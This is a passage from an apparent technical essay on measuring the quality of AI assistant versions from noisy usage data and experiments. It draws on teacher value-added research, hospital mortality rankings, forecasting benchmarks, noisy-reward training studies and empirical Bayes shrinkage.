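The theorem doesn't require logs, but a small experiment gives noisy scores, and logs might reduce the noise. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with 48 difficult news articles and 20 systems for summarising them. For each article, a language model rated one stored summary from each system on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four invented types of user weighted these qualities differently.

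Jin and Syrgkanis constructed both the "logs" and the "experiment" without real users. They created the logs by sampling from the stored summaries under a rule that made the choice of system depend on the article and, to a varying degree, on the type of user. For the experiment, they sampled systems at random. Each method then recommended a system for new articles. The table gives each method's regret, which is the average gap between the best available score and the recommended system's score.

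| Method | 2,000 logs, 20 labels | 2,000 logs, 200 labels | 20,000 logs, 20 labels | 20,000 logs, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Logs alone | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Logs, then a correction from the experiment | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |

The pooled method fits one scoring rule to both the logs and the experiment, and chooses how much weight to give each by testing its predictions on held-out randomised outcomes. With 2,000 logs and 20 randomised labels, it cut regret from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 labels, using the experiment alone gave slightly lower regret than pooling, at 0.0121.

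These differences are small, at most about half a point on a 100-point scale for the first three methods, and chance may explain much of them. The experiment-only method ignores the logs, so the number of logs should not affect it. But its regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logs and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. That difference of 0.0030 is presumably due to sampling luck, and it is about 70% as large as the apparent benefit of the logs, 0.0042.

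Logs alone often did well too. Over 48 settings, their average rank among six methods was 2.83, just ahead of the experiment alone at 2.90 and behind the pooled method at 2.04. Confounding probably had mild effects in this test, because a faithful, clear summary pleases all four types of user to some extent. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the scoring so that each type cared almost entirely about its favourite quality and only very high marks satisfied it, the experiment alone did best. Its regret averaged 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for pooling and 0.0477 for logs alone. Real users who choose their own models may be closer to either version.

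A similar test with stored patches for real software problems also found no method that was best overall. When the score depended mainly on a patch being small and focused, the best results came from using the logs only to learn which features of a patch to look at, then fitting the scores to the experiment. When fixing the problem counted for more than about a quarter of the score, methods that learned from the logged outcomes did better. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that choosing a method for a live product would still require a live randomised trial.

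They also tried a simpler use of the experiment, which adds a model's average residual to its predicted score. If a scoring rule trained on logs predicts 72 percent for a model, and that model's outputs score 6 points below prediction in the experiment, its corrected value is 66 percent. In the summarising test, 800 randomised labels reduced the typical error in the log-trained values from 0.048 to 0.031, but 100 labels, or about five for each of the 20 models, reduced it only to 0.046. For scores trained on the experiment alone, a correction based on 100 labels more than doubled the error.

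### Outputs that nobody received

A developer can save a prompt, its accompanying documents and the state of a repository, then run any number of models on them to see what each would have done, whereas a pupil can't repeat a school year with another teacher.

But replay shows only the output. If 1,000 users received a short fix, a developer can generate the rewrite that each of them might have received instead, but still not know how many would have kept it. When a program can judge the result, as when code has to pass a set of tests, the developer can run the tests on the new output. Passing them doesn't show whether the programmer would have understood or wanted the change. Someone has to receive a similar output to provide that evidence. If a scoring rule is fitted to an experiment with only short fixes, the data contain no evidence about how users respond to rewrites, however many rewrites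 replay generates.

The problem is worse when a person makes the final decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe a trial that randomized whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding on bail. This design lets them compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone, although the algorithm never decided a case in the trial. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on whether to impose cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm or a language model would have made them less accurate. If the algorithm had been scored on the outcomes of cases where the judge saw its recommendation, the score would also have reflected the judge's decisions.

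### Forecasters who answered different questions

When several forecasting systems answer the same question, their errors show how hard it was, and this makes it possible to compare systems that mostly answered different ones. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, issues new questions every two weeks, so systems that joined at different times have faced different questions. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain, the benchmark first ranked systems by their Brier scores, where lower is better, and this stopped working once the questions differed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjustment that replaced it:

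adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

ForecastBench generates some questions from data series, such as whether an inflation rate will rise. It estimates the difficulty of these questions using a statistical model with one effect for each system and one for each question. Value-added models separate the effects of teachers from those of pupils in much the same way. In this invented example, systems A and B have only question 2 in common.

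| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| System B | – | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Difficulty | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.29 | | |

A has the higher raw average, but B scored 0.04 higher on the one question they both answered. The model assumes that B would have the same lead on every question, and it uses that lead to estimate how difficult the other questions are. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, which subtracts from each score the average score of the systems that answered that question. Here it would put B ahead by only 0.02, because only one system answered each of questions 1 and 3, so its score would be compared with itself.

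The comparison between A and B depends on a single question, and in practice the link can be even weaker. Bastani and colleagues compared the language model GPT-4.5 with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, who had made their predictions in July 2024. The two had no questions in common, so the comparison relied entirely on other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this is an extrapolation rather than a contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, makes much the same point. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but warns that the extrapolation becomes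 less reliable with time.

For questions taken from prediction markets, the main leaderboard uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked this against 423,396 forecasts. When the market's score on a question was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, so it gives too much credit to forecasters who happened to get hard questions. Gain-score models make the same mistake with pupils. The mistake hardly affects the comparison with humans, since Dominus estimates that correcting it would change the superforecasters' lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179. In the organisers' own simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

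ForecastBench also limits selective answering. A system must forecast at least 95 percent of the questions to be ranked, and the benchmark treats each missing forecast as a 50 percent guess.

These adjustments are unnecessary when everyone answers the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had a significant lead of 20 points.

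### Testing an adjustment on live traffic

In most usage logs, each request goes to only one model, so the models have no tasks in common. A developer who adjusts the outcomes in such a log for the user, the task and the repository can check the adjustment with the forecast-bias test that economists used on estimates of teacher value-added.

The developer first predicts each version's value from past logs. It then randomly assigns versions to a small share of users for a short period and regresses their outcomes on the predicted value of their assigned version, even if they later switched. As in teacher value-added models, forecast bias is 1 − λ, where λ is the slope of this regression.

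Suppose four versions have these predicted and actual results:

| Version | Predicted share of edits kept | Share kept under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 2 | 56% | 59% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 64% | 61% |

The slope is 0.4, so forecast bias is 60 percent. A predicted lead of 5 points corresponds to an actual lead of about 2 on average, and most of the differences between versions in the adjusted log come from who used each one. Rescaling the predictions would still leave versions 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

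The share of traffic can be small, but the number of users can't. If s is the standard error of each version's result and v its predicted value, the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(v − v̄)²

With 10,000 users per version and one edit each, s is about 0.5 points and the standard error of the slope is about 0.06. The plausible range for λ is then roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which rules out an unbiased adjustment. A product with two million users would need 2 percent of them for this test. With 200 users per version, the range would be about −0.4 to 1.2, which is too wide to be useful. The test needs many more users when the versions have nearly equal predictions, because the sum under the square root is smaller.

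The randomised results are the best guide to how these four versions compare, so the developer no longer needs the adjusted log for them. The regression slope is useful for versions and tasks outside the experiment, if users choose among them in a similar way. Predicting a separate value for each version on each type of task gives the regression more points, and can reveal an adjustment that works for small scripts but fails for large repositories.

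Cursor ran its A/B tests of Composer within Auto, a setting that chooses the model for the user, so the results also apply only to people who use that setting. The tests did not include programmers who insist on picking a model themselves, whose choices make a usage log hardest to interpret.

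## How much signal a noisy outcome carries

Random assignment stops users' choices from biasing a comparison between two versions of an assistant, but one version may still get more generous users by chance. This kind of luck matters more for teachers, because a class has only twenty or thirty pupils. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between providers. It is 0 when the variance is all due to luck and 1 when none of it is.

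### Averaging over pupils and over years

In the model that Chetty and colleagues use, a pupil's residual combines the teacher's effect, a class shock and pupil noise. Averaging the residuals over n pupils a year for t years leaves the teacher's effect unchanged. It divides the variance of the class shocks by t, because each year brings one shock, and the variance of the pupil noise by n × t. If the three parts are independent, their variances add up, and

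reliability = σμ² / [σμ² + (σθ² + σε²/n) / t]

Here σμ² is the variance of teachers' true effects, σθ² that of class shocks and σε² that of pupil noise.

Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and class shocks have a standard deviation of 2, so their variances are 9 and 4. Pupil noise has a variance of 200, which falls to 8 when averaged over a class of 25. One year's average then has a reliability of 9 / (9 + 4 + 8), or 0.43. Three years of data raise it to 0.69. A single class with an unlimited number of pupils would also reach only 0.69, because every pupil in it shares the same shock.

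Nobody can observe a teacher's true effect, but researchers can estimate reliability by comparing years. If luck is independent from year to year, a teacher's averages in two different years share only her true effect, so the correlation between them equals the reliability of one year's average. For elementary mathematics, Chetty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between one year and the next. Earlier studies of elementary teachers found correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. With a correlation of 0.43, a teacher whose class beats its baseline by 10 points this year can expect next year's class to beat its own baseline by about 4.

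The correlation was only 0.25 across a seven-year gap, because teaching quality drifts. The formula assumes that true effects stay the same, so it overstates the value of old data. Any lasting bias also raises the correlation between years and is mistaken for signal.

Scores this noisy often put a teacher on the wrong side of the average. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves, the chance of this is arccos(√reliability) / π, which is 27 percent at a reliability of 0.43 (one year of data) and 19 percent at 0.69 (three years), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Schochet and Chiang, in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimate error rates for comparing a teacher with the average at about 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three. On either calculation, two more years of data prevent only about 30 percent of the mistakes.

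### Teachers' "effects" on height

Teachers don't make their pupils taller, so a sound method should find no teacher effect on height. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) checked this with the records of more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders in New York City, where schools measure pupils every year. It ran common value-added models with height in place of test scores and last year's height in the baseline. In fourth grade, a teacher one standard deviation above average seemed to add 0.22 of a standard deviation to her pupils' height, or about two thirds of an inch. The same models put the effect on test scores at 0.29 in mathematics and 0.26 in reading.

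Sorting explains little of this, since only about 10 percent of the schools seemed to group pupils by height, while more than 60 percent grouped them by their earlier mathematics scores. The height effects also did not persist. The correlation between a teacher's effects in successive years was zero or slightly negative for height, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for mathematics.

Chance differences among individual pupils don't explain much either. Bitler and colleagues randomly shuffled pupils among teachers 499 times and recalculated the effects each time. The shuffled effects had an average standard deviation of about 0.05, a quarter of the figure for pupils' actual teachers, so most of the noise must have affected whole classes at once. This could happen, for example, if a gym teacher measured one class's heights with shoes on. Careless measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation,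 though, because a national survey that used trained measurers gave similar results.

The effects on height disappeared when the team used models that separate lasting teacher effects from class shocks. Effects on mathematics and reading remained, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.20. Simpler models count the variance from class shocks, σθ², as teaching instead of noise. In the invented example above, that mistake would raise the apparent reliability of one year's average from 0.43 to 0.62 (13/21).

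Class shocks affect test scores as well as height. In an earlier version of the paper, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2019) cite a study of Florida teachers by McCaffrey and colleagues. Luck with individual pupils accounted for 30 to 60 percent of the yearly variation in those teachers' scores, and class shocks for 30 to 50 percent of the rest, which works out to between 12 and 35 percent of the total.

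School systems seldom use the models that passed the height test, because those models need several years of data and officials usually want a figure for the current year. The models also treat a real but temporary improvement in a teacher's work as a shock, so they are a poor guide to how well she taught this year.

### Small schools and rare operations

Providers with few cases are overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, studied 840 elementary schools in North Carolina, which honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains each year. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth of schools won at least once, compared with 1.2 percent of the largest tenth. Average gains in mathematics were about the same at every school size, but their variance was more than four times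 as large among the smallest schools, so more of those schools had extreme results, good and bad. Of the elementary schools that received state assistance teams, all but one were among the smallest 40 percent.

Rewarding improvement makes the problem worse, because the change from one year to the next contains the noise of both years. Scores tend to fall back after a lucky year, so if changes were pure noise, consecutive changes would have a correlation of −0.5. Kane and Staiger found −0.45 for schools' average gains in fourth-grade mathematics, which suggests that about 90 percent of the variance in changes was temporary. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina's pupils who were proficient in mathematics rose from 55 to 70 percent, yet only 11 percent of schools improved every year. A developer who compares each release only with the one before it is likely to see similar swings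 and may attribute them to whatever changed in the latest release.

Kane and Staiger pooled several years of data, weighting each year according to its noise and age, and could predict more than twice as much of the variation in future scores as they could from a single year. A simple average of past years achieved more than half of that gain in most cases.

Deaths after surgery are even harder to learn from, because they are rare. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2010), in *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*, calculated the reliability of hospitals' death rates among Medicare patients in 2003 and 2004. For heart bypass operations, reliability was 0.08 at a hospital with 19 cases and 0.75 at one with 781. All their figures for this operation are within 0.02 of n / (n + 240), where n is the number of cases. This is the reliability formula with one period and no shared shock, and it implies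 that a hospital needs about 240 operations before its death rate contains as much signal as noise.

The typical hospital that performed partial pancreas removals did only three in the two years. If the true risk of death is 8 percent, a hospital has a 78 percent chance of completing three operations without a death. Of the 428 hospitals in the best-ranked fifth, 403 had no deaths, but 7.6 percent of the patients in that fifth died over the following two years. Patients in the worst-ranked fifth had 1.42 times the odds of dying, so the ranking carried some information, but a record of no deaths was very weak evidence that a hospital's risk was low.

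Individual surgeons usually have fewer cases than hospitals do. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, describes a study of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals. The median reliability of the physicians' outcomes was 0.1.

Even so, a measure can be far too weak to judge one provider and still be useful for choosing among many. In *Reliability of Surgical Outcomes for Predicting Future Hospital Performance*, Krell, Staiger and Dimick (2014) ranked hospitals on deaths after bowel surgery in 2007 and 2008. They repeated the ranking with a tenth of the cases, which cut average reliability from 0.29 to 0.06. Evaluators commonly ask for 0.7 to 0.9. In the next two years, the fifth of hospitals ranked worst on the smaller sample still had 1.12 times the odds of death of the fifth ranked best, a difference of 0.9 percentage points in death rates. When the ranking used every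 case, the worst fifth had 1.52 times the odds.

### How many outcomes an AI developer needs

AI products generate far more outcomes than schools or hospitals, but the differences between successive versions may be tiny. Suppose users keep about half of all edits. Each edit is then a yes-or-no outcome with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the versions' true keep rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the variance of the true effects is 0.01², or 0.0001. Leaving shared shocks aside, the number of outcomes each version needs for a reliability of R is

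n = [R / (1 − R)] × (0.25 / 0.0001)

A reliability of 0.5 requires 2,500 outcomes per version, and 0.9 requires 22,500. A baseline that explains 40 percent of the variance in outcomes reduces the unexplained variance from 0.25 to 0.15, which cuts these numbers to 1,500 and 13,500. If the true differences between versions were half as large, the developer would need four times as many outcomes.

The calculation treats outcomes as independent, but edits by the same user are not. If 100 users each supply 25 edits, and any two edits by the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,500 edits contain about as much information as 430 independent ones.

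A shock that affects all of a version's users on the same day limits the reliability of that day's data, however many users there are. Suppose server faults and similar problems shift each version's keep rate by a random amount every day, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The shock then has the same variance as the true effects, so one day's reliability cannot exceed 0.5. Going above 0.5 requires data from more days. The table gives the reliability of a version's average, assuming the daily shocks are independent.

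| Outcomes per day | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 25,000 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Running versions at the same time removes some of these shocks from the comparison. A public holiday may lower both keep rates equally and leave the gap between them unchanged, but it would distort a comparison between versions that ran on different days. A fault in a server that handles only one version's traffic distorts the comparison even when the versions run at the same time.

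Cursor is close to the bottom row of the table. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so luck with individual users averages out almost completely, and shared shocks make up most of the remaining noise. Because Cursor replaces each version of Tab within hours, those shocks have little time to average out.

### Why noisy outcomes can still train a model

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to produce a good edit or a bad one, and users keep 60 percent of the good edits and 50 percent of the bad ones. When a user keeps an edit, the probability that it was good rises from 50 percent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 percent, so the developer learns very little about the quality of that edit.

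Training can still use the outcome. If it rewards kept edits and penalises discarded ones, a single outcome moves the model in the right direction 55 percent of the time. Averaging 100 outcomes before adjusting the model raises this to about 84 percent, and averaging 1,000 raises it to more than 99.9 percent. The developer still can't tell which of the 1,000 edits were good. Ranking teachers is harder because each pupil's score is evidence about only one teacher, while every edit is evidence about the same model.

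This helps explain why Jackson and colleagues need large batches to improve Composer. If users kept good edits only 1 percentage point more often than bad ones, instead of 10, the same certainty would take about 100 times as many outcomes. But a large batch doesn't protect against a shock that favours one kind of edit. If a test server fails for an afternoon and users discard long edits because they can't check them, that afternoon's data will push the model toward short edits.

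Researchers have studied noisy rewards mainly by adding errors to the marks on tasks that a program can check. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider a reward that accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. These errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − a − b. In the edits example, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, so the signal is a tenth as strong as with perfect marks.

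El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in their model of training, the AI system still improves on its starting point as long as 1 − a − b is positive, but ends up with a lower success rate than clean rewards would give. Estimating the error rates and correcting for them raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noise with the same two error rates and examines whether learning collapses beyond some threshold. In the formula 1 − a − b, the signal vanishes at the threshold a + b = 1, and beyond it training favours wrong answers.

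Recent experiments disagree about how much harm the errors do. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on 374 short programming problems and reversed every test result in a random 20 percent of the groups of answers. The model scored within 1 point of one trained without errors, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group's results changes the sign of its advantages, so the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 times its true size, and still favours the better answers. Performance dropped substantially at an error rate of 40 percent.

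The pattern of the errors may matter as well as their number. When Plesner and colleagues applied a 10 percent error rate to individual answers, the same model finished about 2 points lower than it did with error-free training, but it lost almost nothing when they applied that rate to whole groups. They ran most of these comparisons only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

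Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave questions fixed wrong answers, so the same errors recurred throughout training. When all the answers were wrong, accuracy on mathematics tests was 8 to 10 percent lower than after training on correct ones. With half the answers wrong, methods designed to handle noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 real database questions and found errors in 62 percent of the reference answers. Training on the uncorrected answers gave accuracy 5 to 12 percent lower than training on the corrected ones.

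Differences in error rates explain some of the disagreement, since Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 percent when a tenth of the answers were wrong. But repeated errors are a form of bias, which larger batches don't reduce. Deployment outcomes probably contain both random and repeated errors. A user who discards a good edit because she is in a hurry adds noise that averages out. If most users keep tidy-looking code with a hidden fault, the model is repeatedly rewarded for writing such code.

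### A height test for AI

A developer can repeat the height study with a placebo outcome, which the model cannot have affected. For a coding assistant, one candidate is whether a user's project passed its tests just before the user first received the version being judged. This could reveal differences between the versions' users. Another is whether the user's internet connection failed during the day, which could reveal problems that affect many users at once.

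The developer applies the same baseline and averaging to the placebo as to the real outcome. It then shuffles the version labels among users many times, as Bitler and colleagues shuffled pupils among teachers, to find how large the apparent effects would be from individual luck alone. Suppose each of 20 versions has 2,500 users, and about half of all users' projects passed their tests. With luck alone, the standard deviation of the versions' placebo scores would be 1 point. If the actual standard deviation is 3 points, the variance is 9 instead of 1, and something other than individual luck must explain the difference. If the versions' scores for kept edits also have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the developer has little reason to believe the versions differ in quality.

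Repeating the placebo test with new data helps find the cause. Placebo effects that don't recur, like those on height, suggest temporary shocks, whose influence will shrink with more days of data. If the same versions come out ahead again, they probably attract different users.

A reassuring placebo result is weaker evidence than a worrying one. New York's schools often grouped pupils by mathematics scores but rarely by height, so the height test could not show how much that grouping distorts teachers' value-added scores in mathematics. A developer should therefore choose a placebo closely related to the real outcome. One option is the share of edits that users kept before they switched to the new version, provided the baseline doesn't already include it.

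## What shrinkage repairs and what it hides

If a hospital admits only two heart-attack patients, its death rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. All three figures would mislead, because about 16 percent of such patients die nationally, and Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, consider it extremely unlikely that any hospital's true rate is outside 5 to 25 percent. Shrinkage replaces the hospital's raw rate with an estimate nearer the average. The usual method, empirical Bayes, uses data from the whole group of providers to determine how far to move each score.

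### How far to pull a score

Let y be a provider's average residual, μ its true effect and s² the variance of the luck in y. The standard model assumes that luck and true effects both follow bell curves, and that true effects have an average of zero and a variance of τ². Once y is known, the probability of each possible μ is proportional to

exp[−μ²/(2τ²) − (y − μ)²/(2s²)]

The first term favours values near zero, where most providers are, and the second favours values near the score. They balance where μ/τ² = (y − μ)/s², which gives

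estimate = R × y, with R = τ² / (τ² + s²)

remaining variance = (1 − R) × τ²

R is the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.4 keeps 40 percent of its distance from the average.

The formula needs τ², which can't be observed, so empirical Bayes estimates it from the spread of all the scores. That spread includes both true differences and luck. Suppose 20 versions of a coding assistant each make 400 edits, which users keep or discard, and each outcome has a variance of 0.25. Luck then gives each version's keep rate a variance of 0.25/400, or 6.25 in squared percentage points. If the variance of the 20 scores is 10.25, true differences account for the other 4, a standard deviation of 2 points. With only 20 versions, the estimate of 4 is rough, with a standard error of about 3.3. With 4,000 hospitals and the same variances, the standard error would be about 0.2.

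Shrinkage makes each estimate biased. A provider with true effect μ gets Rμ on average, which is too close to zero. In exchange, the variance due to luck falls from s² to R²s², and the expected squared error is

(1 − R)²μ² + R²s²

Averaged over all providers, the squared error of the shrunken scores is R × s², compared with s² for the raw scores. For the 20 versions, shrinkage reduces it from 6.25 to 2.4. No other fixed multiple of the scores gives a smaller average squared error, even if the true effects don't follow a bell curve. Chetty and colleagues rely on this when they use regression to choose the weights on a teacher's past class averages that minimise squared forecast errors.

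Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for unusual providers. In the example, it increases the expected squared error for any version whose true effect is more than 3.8 points from the average, which is about 6 percent of versions. If a version is truly 6 points better than average, its expected estimate is only 2.3 points.

Shrinkage matters most when some scores are based on far more data than others. The two versions below come from a group whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points.

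| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, relative to average | +4 | +2 |
| Outcomes | 400 | 40,000 |
| Standard error of the score | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Shrunken estimate | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Remaining standard deviation | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 95 percent range | −1.5 to +4.6 | +1.5 to +2.5 |

Shrinkage narrowly reverses the order. The probability that B is actually better is about 60 percent, so Simon's rule of taking the better odds means choosing B. If both versions had 400 outcomes, shrinkage would multiply their scores by the same number and leave the order unchanged.

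Shrinkage can greatly narrow the range of real scores. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* covers 43,247 Swedish patients who had a first heart attack between 2007 and 2009. Before any adjustment for how ill the patients were, death rates at the 68 hospitals ranged from 3.5 to 17.3 percent. After shrinkage, they ranged from 6.3 to 12.2 percent.

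### Small hospitals on Medicare's website

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, published hospital death rates on its Hospital Compare website. Its model adjusted for patients' risk and shrank each hospital's rate toward the national average. Critics complained that this made hospitals look too similar. Ash and colleagues, a committee that Medicare's administrators had commissioned to review the method, answered that it is appropriate to shrink the reported differences a lot when the true differences are small.

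A second complaint, which was harder to answer, was that shrinkage can hide poor results at small hospitals. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues studied 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals that treated few such patients. Suppose small hospitals are on average 8 points worse than the national figure, and their scores have a reliability of 0.1. Shrinking their scores toward the national average makes them look only 0.8 points worse on average. These errors don't cancel across small hospitals, because the formula pulls nearly all their scores in the same direction.

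*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on later patients. A single small hospital has too few patients to prove its estimate wrong, so the team pooled the 747 hospitals with the fewest heart-attack cases, at most 23 each over three years. They matched each of the 1,302 patients at these hospitals with five similar patients at the busiest ones. They compared the actual death rates with the predictions of Medicare's model and of a model that shrinks each hospital's estimate toward the average for hospitals that treat a similar number of heart-attack patients.

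| | Small hospitals | Large hospitals, matched patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Predicted, one national average | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Predicted, average for that volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

Medicare's model missed most of the gap, and allowing for volume recovered most of it. The check tests whether the individual predictions, added up, match what is known about the group, so it doesn't depend on knowing any individual hospital's true quality.

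Whether using volume is fair depends on where it enters the calculation. Suppose 15 percent of a small hospital's patients would die at an average hospital, but 20 percent of such patients die at small hospitals generally. If volume goes into the baseline, the expected rate becomes 20 percent, and a small hospital where 20 percent die looks average, which excuses poor performance. If volume goes only into the shrinkage target, the baseline stays at 15 percent, but a small hospital with hardly any data is presumed to be 5 points worse than average.

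Ash and colleagues reject the first option because the public wants to compare every hospital with the same national standard. But a member of the committee argued for it in a talk listed by the American Public Health Association, saying it would give good hospitals of every size a better chance of recognition.

On the second option, the committee neither endorsed nor rejected volume as a target, and gave three reasons for caution. First, some small hospitals are good, and a low target would pull their estimates down. Muise (2010), in *Mortality Linked to Hospital Volume in Acute Conditions*, quotes researchers who found lower death rates at busier hospitals but also excellent outcomes for many patients at less busy ones. Second, low volume may result from poor quality, if patients avoid a hospital with a bad record. Third, small hospitals' patients may be sicker in ways that the risk adjustment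 misses.

George and colleagues partly address the concern that patients avoid bad hospitals. They repeated the analysis using the number of beds each hospital had in 2008, before any of the deaths in their data, and still found a strong association with mortality. They have no similar check for unrecorded illness. Patients at the small hospitals were on average six years older than those at the large ones before matching, and had more dementia and pneumonia, so they may well have differed in other ways too. Part of the 8.5-point gap could therefore come from unrecorded differences between the patients.

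Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, examined how much the choice of target affects the star ratings patients see. They rated 1,166 hospitals on deaths after heart-valve replacement, using each target in turn. Among hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, 29 percent changed rating, and 56 of the 93 with three stars under the standard method dropped to one or two. Only about one in ten larger hospitals changed rating. Medicare doesn't publish results based on fewer than 25 cases, so Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method doesn't distort the ratings it does publish.

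As a group, hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37 percent more deaths than expected, yet their typical shrunken ratio was 0.98, slightly better than average. Their star ratings mostly stayed the same, but a patient who read the death rate would still have been misled.

Neither target suits every purpose. A patient considering a small hospital for a valve replacement should want the most accurate prediction, including what can be inferred from other small hospitals' results, but a hospital facing a penalty can fairly object to being judged on what happened elsewhere. Chandra and colleagues let quality depend on volume in their hospital estimates, which predicted the change in deaths after hospital closures fairly well. This is some support for using volume in predictions.

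### When precision is related to quality

The hospital dispute is one case of a wider problem. The standard formula assumes that a provider's quality is unrelated to how precisely researchers can measure it. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, shows what happens when this is false, using estimates of how well children from low-income families do as adults, depending on the American neighbourhood where they grew up. A housing programme in Seattle used similar estimates to choose promising neighbourhoods.

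One measure is the chance that a Black child from a lower-income family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Neighbourhoods with few poor Black families have imprecise estimates because they have few children to count, and they also tend to be richer and offer better prospects. Standard shrinkage pulls these estimates hardest, toward an average that is too low for them. This is the opposite of the hospital case, where the least precise scores tended to belong to the worst providers. For a few of the 15 measures that Chen studied, choosing neighbourhoods by shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by raw ones. For the measure the Seattle programme actually used, the relationship between precision and prospects was mild, and shrinkage still helped.

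Chen's remedy lets both the average and the spread of true effects vary with the standard error, so each estimate moves toward the average for places measured about as precisely. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, this achieved more than 90 percent of the possible reduction in squared error for every measure. Standard shrinkage achieved 70 percent on average and as little as 40 percent for some measures. For selecting the best neighbourhoods, Chen's method typically improved on standard shrinkage by about three times as much as standard shrinkage improved on raw scores.

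A developer can create the same problem by giving more traffic to versions that did well in internal tests. The weaker versions then have the fewest outcomes, and shrinkage pulls their estimates up toward an average that the stronger versions have raised. Shrinking each version's estimate toward the value its internal test results predict would avoid this.

The bell curve can also describe true effects poorly. Suppose nine in ten prompt changes do nothing, one in ten raises the keep rate by 6 points, and each change's score has a standard error of 2.5 points.

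| Score | Standard shrinkage | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| +6 | +2.4 | +4.0 |

Useless and useful changes are equally likely to produce a score of +3, so that score leaves the chance of a useful change at one in ten. A score of +6 raises the chance to about two in three. The standard formula shrinks +3 too little and +6 too much, because it multiplies every distance from the average by the same number. Newer methods estimate the shape of the distribution from the scores themselves. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) cites a study of teachers in North Carolina and Los Angeles in which such a method improved on standard shrinkage, especially for the teachers at the extremes, whom policies usually target. But the extremes contain few providers, so estimating the shape there takes a large group, more than twenty versions of an assistant.

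### Estimating well and choosing well

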